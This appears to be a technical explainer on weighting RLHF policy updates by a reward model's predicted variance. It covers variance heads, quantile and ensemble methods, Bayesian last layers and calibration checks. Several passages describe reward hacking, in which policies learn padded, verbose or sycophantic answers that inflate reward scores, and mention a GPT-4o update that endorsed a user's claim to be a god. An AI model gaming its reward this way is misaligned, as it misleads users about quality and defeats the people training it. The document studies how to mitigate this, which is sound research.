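# Weighting policy updates by a reward model's predicted variance

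## What a reliability weight does in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The scores are estimates, and some are much less accurate than others. A reliability weight is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a score's effect on training when the predicted variance, the reward model's estimate of its own error, is large.

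### From comparisons to scores

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the three stages of the standard procedure. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. Second, they sample pairs of answers from that model, ask annotators which answer in each pair is better, and fit the reward model to the choices. Third, they use reinforcement learning to change the language model, called the policy from here on, so that its answers score higher.

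The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the collected comparisons, which amounts to classifying which answer won. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course on the method that only differences between scores count, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) conclude from this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that scores are meaningful only within one prompt. For example, a 7 on a cooking question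 is not comparable to a 7 on a legal question.

The formula has no term for uncertainty about a score. A predicted probability of 50% can mean that two answers are equally good or that the network learned nothing useful about either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) states that scalar reward models trained this way provide no measure of uncertainty. Predicting a variance therefore requires an addition, such as extra outputs or several models whose scores can differ.

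Scalar Bradley-Terry models remain the default, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor, though some large developers no longer use them. DeepSeek-V4 learned from a generative judge that follows a written rubric, and Kimi K3 from a judge that ranks answers in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the observed errors.

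### From scores to updates

The policy is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers, with parameters $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods sample answers from it, score them, and move the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is how much better the answer scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with larger values of $|A|$ producing larger changes. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value, as Lambert shows in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

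Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets its baseline from the policy's other answers. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and standardises their scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token (word fragment) of answer $i$ then receives the same advantage. Comparing answers within a prompt suits Bradley-Terry scores, but dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where the scores barely differ, a bias that Lambert discusses. If four answers are equally good and their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors, standardisation scales those errors up to the size of a real difference in quality. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, and Agnihotri and Kapoor use it so that their reward keeps its original scale in the update.

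Most recipes also charge the policy for moving. The full objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price. This KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model was accurate to begin with. It is a blunt instrument, since the price of a departure is the same whether the reward model scores the new answers well or badly.

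### Reward hacking and drift

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 produced a related failure, a model that endorsed a user's claim to be a god. Reward hacking differs from overfitting in that the policy also scores higher on new prompts, but the higher scores no longer reflect better quality.

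Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for new human judgements by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of annotators. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels and optimised answers against the proxy. Past a certain point, the gold score fell as the proxy score rose.

Part of the cause is that the comparisons use answers from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and each update moves the policy away from those answers. Ackermann and colleagues show that, unless the reward model can represent human judgement exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's, even with unlimited comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes how the policy arrives at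 styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparison data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The resulting errors do not average out, because training reinforces the highest-scoring answers, which include a disproportionate share of overrated ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how an unreliable reward score can damage a policy update. A prompt asks for a brief and practical tip, and the policy produces four answers. One is short and useful and scores 8.0. Another is long, full of bold type and buzzwords, and scores 20.0. The group mean is 9.0 and the standard deviation is about 6.6, so the padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one gets −0.15, and the update makes the useful answer less likely.

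### The weighted update

A reliability weight adds one factor to the policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \propto w(x,y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1,$$

where $w$ falls as the predicted variance of the score rises. The rule that turns the variance into $w$ is the gate, and it can take several forms. At $w = 1$ the update is the ordinary one, and at $w = 0$ the answer drops out of it.

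In the example above, Pan and colleagues expect the padded answer to have a high predicted variance. Its weight would then be near zero, which would almost eliminate its advantage of +1.66. The useful answer, with a score of 8.0, would still have a negative advantage, because their formula uses the ordinary group mean as the baseline and the padded answer's inflated score of 20.0 keeps that mean above 8.0. A bad score can therefore still affect the other answers through the baseline, even when its own answer has almost no weight.

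The weight cannot change the sign of an advantage. It brings the advantage closer to zero from either side, so that a doubtful answer counts as roughly average for its prompt, neither encouraged nor discouraged much. (Subtracting the variance from the reward works differently, since it can push the policy away from doubtful answers.)

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) shows that a related weight, which applies to whole prompts, changes the training objective because the expected weighted gradient no longer equals the expected GRPO gradient. With a reliability weight, the policy learns mostly from answers whose scores have low predicted variance. This is a good trade-off if those scores really are more accurate. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes this condition an explicit assumption: the expected gap between the learned reward and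 the true one is bounded by a function that increases with uncertainty. If the assumption fails, the gate discards accurate scores and lets inaccurate ones through.

### Four quantities called variance

Papers in this area use "variance" for at least four things, and a result about one of them often says little about the others.

Uncertainty here means how far the reward model's score for a single answer to a single prompt may be from the correct value. Pan and colleagues obtain this uncertainty from the width of an interval around the score.

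GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores across sampled answers. A large spread can be useful, because it may mean that some answers are better than others and the policy has something to learn. When every answer in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If scoring errors are independent of true quality, the observed variance in a group is roughly the variance of the true rewards plus the average error variance. Pan and colleagues therefore subtract the error variance, which they call noise, to keep the variance of the true rewards, which they call signal. Other methods estimate uncertainty from the group of answers alone. The weight in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* falls when a prompt's answers differ in meaning, which indicates that the policy is undecided, though the reward model might still score all of those answers correctly.

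Rewards often have several components, such as helpfulness and safety, and one answer can score very differently on each. Clear instructions for a dangerous experiment might deserve 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Both scores can be accurate, and they differ because the two aims conflict. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies the common practice of combining components in a weighted sum under GRPO. Those weights set the priority of each component and are the same for every answer, whereas a reliability weight changes from one answer to the next.

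Gradient noise is the random variation in policy updates from batch to batch. Each batch samples only a few of the many possible answers, so two batches from the same policy give different updates, even with a perfect reward model. Multiplying updates by weights below 1 tends to reduce this variation whatever the weights are based on, so a smoother training run is weak evidence that the predicted variance is accurate.

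### Disagreement and ignorance

Uncertainty about a single score has two sources. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), gives the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data.

Disagreement among annotators illustrates aleatoric uncertainty. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Asking a thousand more annotators would only measure the split more precisely. Calling such disagreement "noise" is slightly misleading, because much of it has identifiable causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference data into ten categories and traced most of them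 to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences of taste in style. A clearer prompt might remove some of these disagreements.

A reward model trained only on English comparisons has epistemic uncertainty about answers to a Swahili prompt. Swahili speakers might agree completely about which answer is better, but the model has no data from which to learn that. A few thousand labelled Swahili comparisons would reduce the uncertainty.

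The Swahili prompt gives the simplest case for a smaller update. Its score may be wrong in an unknown direction, and training tends to favor responses that the reward model scores too high. A smaller update limits the harm until better information is available. Sometimes it is available immediately. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger model instead of reducing their effect.

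Down-weighting contested questions needs a different justification, because the score may contain no error. If annotators split evenly between two answers, a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, which accurately reflects their average preference. The gap between the scores is already zero, so there is little advantage to shrink before standardisation. One reason to down-weight these questions anyway is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn a tiny gap into a full-sized update. Another is the value judgement that a narrow majority's taste in style should not become everybody's default. The drawback is that more labelling will not raise the weight, so the policy keeps learning little from the questions that divide people.

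Some methods do not separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among annotators, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the reward model's training. Singha combines disagreement among several value estimates with variance among simulated annotators in a single filter, and tests it on grid worlds and simulated robots, where differences in taste about prose do not arise. Methods for language models tend to capture one kind or the other. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report uncertainty, a model that outputs a mean and a variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained reward models represents epistemic uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues argue that a variance term helps against reward hacking only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. A gate driven by annotator disagreement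 could therefore work as designed and still give full weight to an answer in a language the reward model was barely trained on, such as Swahili.

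## Getting a variance from a reward model

A reward model can predict a variance through a second output next to the score. This method takes the least compute and mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Using several complete reward models takes the most compute, and their disagreement captures epistemic uncertainty. The training labels also matter, because comparisons between answers do not determine how large a variance should be.

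### A second output for the variance

Suppose that annotators have given each answer a numerical rating $R$. The language model inside the reward model turns the prompt and answer into a vector, the hidden state. Two small linear layers convert this vector into a mean $\mu$, which serves as the score, and a variance $\sigma^2$. If ratings follow a normal distribution with that mean and variance, the negative log-likelihood of one rating is, up to a constant,

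$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2.$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and requires no uncertainty labels. Suppose the score misses a rating by 2. The loss is 2.0 with a predicted variance of 1, about 1.2 with a variance of 4, and about 1.5 with a variance of 16. A variance of 4, the squared error, minimises the loss. Across many similar answers, the best variance is their average squared error, which includes both the scatter of the ratings and any systematic mistake in the score. The logarithm stops the network from lowering the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. The network usually outputs $\log \sigma^2$, which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

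The gradients show how the two outputs affect each other:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - R}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (R-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

In the gradient for $\mu$, the error is divided by the predicted variance, so a rating has less influence on the score when that variance is high. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). It reduced the effect of noisy labels in their image experiments. It resembles a reliability weight, but it applies to training the reward model, one stage before training the policy.

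The drawback is that dividing by the predicted variance weakens the correction for a large error whether the rating is noisy or the network hasn't learned that kind of answer yet. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) shows that this effect reinforces itself. Once the predicted variance matches the squared error, the gradient for the score has size $1/|\mu - R|$, so an answer with an error of 0.1 has a gradient 20 times as large as an answer with an error of 2. Under ordinary squared error, the answer with the error of 2 would have the larger gradient, by the same factor.

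Their simplest demonstration is a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained with the Gaussian likelihood still fitted it badly after 10 million updates, while one trained with squared error fitted it well after 100,000. In a dataset of simulated sliding objects, the points the network neglected were the most important ones, where objects interacted. Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, treated as a constant when differentiating, so the gradient with respect to the predicted score $\mu$ is $(\mu - R)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ gives the predicted score the same gradient as squared error. A value of 0.5 was generally the best compromise.

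In a reward model, this fault could affect answers that are rare and hard to judge, such as long proofs. The model would score them inaccurately and predict a high variance. The variance would accurately reflect the error, but the training method would have caused part of that error, and a gate would then slow the policy's learning on the same answers.

A bigger limitation is that the loss is computed only on rated answers. For an answer unlike any of them, no term in the loss pushes $\sigma^2$ up, so the predicted variance is just the linear layer's extrapolation. Kendall and Gal therefore warn that aleatoric variance alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data. If the policy finds a new format that the reward model overrates, the variance head may well predict a small error.

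### The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of head on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The model, called URM, starts from an existing reward model and trains for one pass on HelpSteer 2, a dataset that rates answers separately on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The head outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each attribute. Fixed weights or a small gating network then combine the attribute scores into one reward.

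URM's overall uncertainty is the unweighted sum of the attribute variances, which is questionable. If the attributes are independent, as the model assumes, the variance of a weighted sum is $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. An attribute with a weight of 0.1 therefore contributes 1% of its variance to the reward's variance, but all of it to URM's uncertainty. A very uncertain verbosity score could make an answer look unreliable even though it hardly affects the reward.

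Lou and colleagues tried two training losses. One is the Gaussian likelihood above. The other draws a random score from the predicted distribution and compares it with the rating by squared error. Writing $s$ for the standard deviation, the random score is $\mu + \alpha s$, where $\alpha$ is a standard normal draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[(\mu + \alpha s - R)^2\big] = (\mu - R)^2 + 2(\mu-R)\,s\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha] + s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] = (\mu - R)^2 + s^2.$$

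The $s^2$ term is lowest at $s = 0$ for every answer, however much annotators disagree about it. The same conclusion follows from the gradient with respect to $\log s$, which an appendix to the paper gives as $2s^2$ and which is therefore never negative. Lou and colleagues observed the predicted value shrinking to about 0.01. It doesn't reach zero because the gradient shrinks with it.

The variant with almost no variance was also the one that scored best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that counts how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Lou and colleagues compared it with the likelihood-trained head and with a head that outputs only scores, using two starting models:

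| Model | Starting from Skywork-RM | Starting from Fsfairx-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, unchanged | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Head with scores only | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Head trained by sampled squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Head trained by Gaussian likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

These results provide little evidence about the value of predicting a variance. In expectation, sampled squared error gives $\mu$ the same gradient as in the scores-only head, so its advantage of 0.9 to 1.6 points cannot come from learning how preferences are distributed. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws make the model more robust. The comparison is also uneven, because the winning variant averages the weights of two trained models and the likelihood-trained one doesn't. Some of the 92.9 comes from the gating network, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark. Without that network, the average over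 the four test categories is about 92.6, roughly the same as the starting model's.

A developer who chose URM by its benchmark score would get a standard deviation near zero for every answer, so a gate based on it would leave almost every update at full strength. Lou and colleagues suggest that the shrunken standard deviation may still indicate how familiar an input is, but they used the likelihood-trained version in all their experiments on uncertainty.

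The ensemble version, URME, consists of three URMs with different random seeds, head initialisations and batches of data. Its uncertainty can be measured as the largest gap between any two members' rewards, which reflects their disagreement, or as the largest variance that any member predicts. That variance still comes from a single member's head, so it has the same weakness on unfamiliar inputs as an ordinary URM.

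Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, as out-of-distribution inputs. URM's variance and both of URME's measures were higher on these than on examples from HelpSteer 2. This is an easy test, because the problems look nothing like conversations, and the HelpSteer 2 examples came from the training set and were selected for consistent ratings. During training, a policy produces fluent answers that differ from the reward model's data in much subtler ways.

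The filtering results are more informative. On 2,000 held-out prompts, URM and URME ranked answers more accurately once Lou and colleagues removed the answers with high uncertainty. They also tested URM on a policy's own answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each round, the policy answered 8,000 prompts, URM ranked the answers, and the researchers trained the policy on the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty. URM did better than the reward model recommended for that policy when they used this filter, but much worse when they trained on all the pairs, and the policy then degenerated.

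Lou and colleagues also trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and penalised answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. A GPT-4 judge preferred the policy trained without the penalty to the starting one in 60.2% of comparisons. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all improved on this, and 50 worked best, probably because the lower thresholds left too few answers to learn from. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks one of several answers, URM and URME both chose better answers as the number of candidates grew.

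These experiments suggest that the likelihood-trained variance contains useful information about a policy's answers. The evidence is indirect, since nobody measured the reward model's error on those answers. If the variance rose with length, for example, the penalty could help by keeping answers short.

### Predicting quantiles instead of a variance

A normal distribution describes some disagreements badly. If half the annotators rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, the fitted normal distribution has its peak at 3, a rating that nobody gave. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) avoids this problem by predicting quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings fall below.

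The training method uses the pinball loss. For a rating $R$, a predicted quantile $q$ and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

$$\rho_\tau(R, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(R - q) & \text{if } R \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - R) & \text{if } R < q. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, a prediction one point too low has a loss of 0.9, and one a point too high has a loss of 0.1. Raising $q$ therefore lowers the average loss until only 10% of the ratings lie above it. Repeating this for a range of $\tau$ values outlines the whole distribution. A gate could then use the variance of the predicted quantiles or the distance between a low one and a high one.

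Dorka's Quantile Reward Model trains one linear layer per quantile and attribute on top of a frozen Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, so training takes little compute. A gating network sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt, and the model takes the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at each level. If an answer certainly deserves 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, equal weights put every quantile of the combined reward at 0.5. The difference between the two scores adds no spread, which suits a weight meant to reflect reliability. However, averaging by level assumes that the attributes' errors rise and fall together. With equal weights, two attributes that each have a standard deviation of 1 would give a combined standard deviation of 1, whereas independent errors would give about 0.71.

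The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a multi-attribute model of the same size that outputs single scores. Dorka also trained a policy on a reward that emphasises the lower end of the distribution, and that policy produced fewer extremely bad answers. Dorka presents the method as a model of aleatoric uncertainty. Like the loss used to train a variance head, the pinball loss does not constrain predictions for answers outside the training data.

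### Ensembles

Building an ensemble means training several scorers on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. For $K$ members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and mean $\bar r$, the estimated variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2.$$

Training pushes the members of an ensemble towards similar predictions on answers like those in the training data. On other answers, differences in their starting weights or in the order of their data can still lead to different predictions. Disagreement therefore tends to rise as answers become less like the training data, though this isn't guaranteed.

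The members of an ensemble can share more or less of the network. Using $K$ full reward models leaves the most room for disagreement, but it multiplies the compute for training and scoring by $K$. An option that needs less compute keeps one language model frozen and gives each member its own adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to the model's layers, though scoring an answer still takes $K$ separate passes. Several small heads can instead read the same hidden state after a single pass, which takes even less compute. *RewardUQ* describes a version that penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, which preserves some variety. Monte Carlo dropout uses one model and scores the answer several times, randomly switching off parts of the hidden state each time and treating the results as members.

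If the heads share a frozen language model that maps a correct proof and a flawed one to nearly the same vector, every head will give the two proofs nearly the same score, and the agreement will look like confidence. *RewardUQ* reports that methods relying on a frozen model work better when that model has already been trained to predict preferences. Separate models still learn from the same comparisons, so if annotators favoured long answers, all the members will probably overrate padding, and their variance will not reveal it.

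Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of disagreement. For roughly normal scores, the relative standard error of the variance estimated from $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five members. If the true variance is 1, five-member estimates of 0.3 and 1.7 are both within one standard error. The error is 100% for three members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. A steep gate would turn much of this noise into differences between weights, so two answers with the same true variance could have very different effects on the policy.

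Bradley-Terry training causes another problem because it fixes only the differences between scores. Suppose one member gives four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The two agree on every comparison, yet the formula gives a variance of 12.5 for each answer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* points out that the offset between members can differ from prompt to prompt, so a high ensemble variance may mean only that the members reached equivalent solutions. The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* uses a training penalty to keep scores centred on zero, which reduces the problem.

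With GRPO, a more direct fix is to subtract each member's mean score for a group of answers from its scores in that group before calculating the variance. This works because GRPO uses only differences within a group. In the example, both members would then give −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the variance would correctly be zero.

### Bayesian last layers and distance-aware heads

A Bayesian last layer gets an epistemic variance from a single model. The score is a linear function of the hidden state, $r = \theta^\top z$, and the method estimates a distribution over the weights $\theta$ instead of one best value. The version in *RewardUQ* starts from a normal distribution around zero with variance $1/\lambda$ and uses the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. The variance of a score is then

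$$\sigma^2(z) = z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers in comparison $i$. The factor $w_i$ is larger when the model considers the two answers close, and *RewardUQ* leaves it out to save computation.

The matrix $H$ records which differences between answers the training data has covered. Suppose one direction in the hidden state represents the use of tables, and $\lambda = 1$. If 100 comparisons differed by one unit in that direction, the variance of the weight on that direction is about 0.01. If none did, the variance is still 1, and an answer full of tables gets an uncertain score. With $w_i$ left out and the language model frozen, the labels don't affect $H$, so the variance measures only coverage and doesn't rise when annotators disagree.

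The variance takes little extra computation to get. Hahami and colleagues put it at one forward pass plus a matrix-vector product, in which the number of multiplications grows with the square of the hidden state's size. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the product takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the language model performs for each token.

The method covers only uncertainty about the last layer's weights and takes the hidden state as given. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derive confidence intervals for a linear head while allowing for annotators who differ in reliability, but they also assume that the true reward is linear in known features. More comparisons make the intervals narrower even if the features lack the information needed to judge an answer.

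A Bayesian last layer also has a form of the offset problem. Anything the hidden states of two answers share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out of $d_i$, so the data doesn't constrain the weights on that part. The shared part can therefore raise the variance without affecting any comparison. Subtracting the group's mean hidden state from $z$ before computing the variance would remove it.

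*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a related head, a Gaussian process whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It replaces the last layer of a reward model that takes a prompt and two answers together and predicts the difference in reward. Spectral normalisation limits how much the model's layers can stretch their inputs, which helps to keep distances in the hidden state meaningful.

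To make this affordable, the head passes the hidden state $h$ through many fixed random cosine functions, giving a vector $\phi(h)$, and learns a linear prediction $g = \phi(h)^\top \beta$. After training, one more pass over the data computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the head outputs

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(h)}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u},$$

where $\lambda$ is now a scaling factor for the uncertainty. Dividing by $u$ moves doubtful comparisons towards a tie. If $g = 2$ and $u = 1.4$, the predicted preference drops from 88% to 81%. The average $u$ was higher on two external benchmarks than on the training and validation data, which is a more realistic test than random multiplication problems, since the benchmarks contain ordinary prompts and answers.

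Comparing answers directly avoids arbitrary offsets, but a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. Each comparison also gives an uncertainty $u$ for a pair rather than a reliability weight for one answer. A gate would therefore need a rule for combining the uncertainties, such as averaging $u$ over all the pairs that include the answer.

### Why comparisons do not fix the variance

A variance head learns from ratings, which come with a scale. Most preference data consists of comparisons, which do not. Some reward models nevertheless fit a mean and variance to comparisons, among them the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM). If two rewards are independent and normal, the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

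$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that this probability stays the same if every mean shifts by a constant, or if every mean and standard deviation grows by the same factor. For example, a 60% preference fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, and equally a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4. No amount of comparison data can choose between them. Liu and colleagues meet a similar ambiguity between the size of rewards and the reliability of annotators, and resolve it by fixing part of the reliability function in advance.

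A gate threshold such as "halve the weight when the variance exceeds 1" has no fixed meaning if the same data allows every variance to be 16 times larger. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so this factor could also differ between prompts without changing any prediction. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show that scores are less reliable for a medical question than for a cooking question.

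Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per answer. The labels record whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, which amounts to sorting answers into bad, normal and good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

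Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the low one with probability 84% and the high one with probability 50%. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the standard deviation is about 2 and the mean is 1. If the first probability were 98%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would fall to about 1. A single threshold would not be enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

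In simulations with known means and variances, Fang and colleagues recovered both using the two labels. Their method also clearly outperformed an ordinary Gaussian model when they corrupted up to 40% of the labels. On real data, predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without the extra labels, which suggests that the variance output partly duplicated the score. Adding the labels weakened this correlation. With training data from MultiPref, a set of comparisons by several annotators, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% to 80.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash provided the labels. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the same reward model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a plain Bradley-Terry model.

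The source of the labels limits how the variance can be interpreted. Existing datasets rarely sort individual answers by quality, so Fang and colleagues took scores from another reward model or a language-model judge and split them into three labels at two quantiles. The derivation assumes that each label reflects a random draw from the range of human opinion, but these labels come from one automated score per answer. The resulting variance has a definite scale, but that scale depends on the scoring model, and some of the gain in accuracy may be knowledge transferred from that model. The extra labels also don't help with unfamiliar answers, where the variance head still extrapolates.

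The table lists the methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | Kind of uncertainty | Added cost | Expected behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head, Gaussian likelihood | Aleatoric, plus poor fit on training data | One linear layer; needs ratings | Extrapolates, so the variance may be low |
| Variance head, sampled squared error | Almost none, as the variance shrinks towards zero | One linear layer; needs ratings | Probably stays near zero |
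| Quantile heads | Aleatoric, including skewed or split opinion | One linear layer per quantile; needs ratings | Extrapolates, so the spread may be low |
| Gaussian model with two anchor labels | Aleatoric, on a scale set by the labels | One linear layer and two coarse labels per answer | Extrapolates, so the variance may be low |
| Bayesian last layer | Epistemic, for the last layer only | One matrix-vector product per answer | Rises for differences that training pairs did not cover, if the hidden state represents them |
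| Distance-aware pairwise head | Epistemic | Modified layers, an extra pass over the data, and one model pass per pair | Rises with distance from the training pairs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Approximately epistemic | Repeated passes through the part after the dropout | Rises if the random masks lead to different scores |
| Ensemble of heads | Epistemic, for the heads only | Several small heads and one shared pass | Usually rises, but misses errors in the shared hidden state |
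| Ensemble of adapters | Epistemic | One adapter and one pass per member | Usually rises, but misses errors that members share |
| Ensemble of full models | Epistemic; also aleatoric if members predict variances, as in URME | Training and scoring costs multiplied by the number of members | Usually rises, but misses biases in the common training data |

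## Testing whether the predicted variance matches the error

Two methods can give very different variances for the same answer, and both can be wrong. A developer therefore needs to compare the predicted variance with real errors before using it to weight updates. The comparison should show whether answers with a higher predicted variance have larger errors, and whether the variance is the right size.

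### Comparing predicted and observed errors

Suppose for now that the developer knows the correct reward $r^*$ of every answer. GRPO uses only differences within a group of answers, so the relevant error leaves out any offset that the whole group shares:

$$e_i = (r_i - \bar r) - (r_i^* - \bar r^*).$$

The predicted variance should describe the centred score too.

One answer is not enough for a test, because a very uncertain score can be right by luck. The usual solution is to sort the answers by predicted variance, split them into bins, and compare the average predicted variance in each bin with the average squared error. Here is an invented example with two reward models that predict the same variances:

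| Answers by predicted variance | Average predicted variance | Average squared error, model A | Average squared error, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Second fifth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Third fifth | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 2.0 | 18.0 | 1.7 |
| Highest fifth | 4.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 |

Model A's variances are nine times too small, but they rank the answers correctly by error. Model B's average predicted variance is 1.54, equal to its average squared error, but its variances do not indicate which scores are wrong. A test that only compares average variance with average squared error over all the answers would favour B, although only A's variance is useful.

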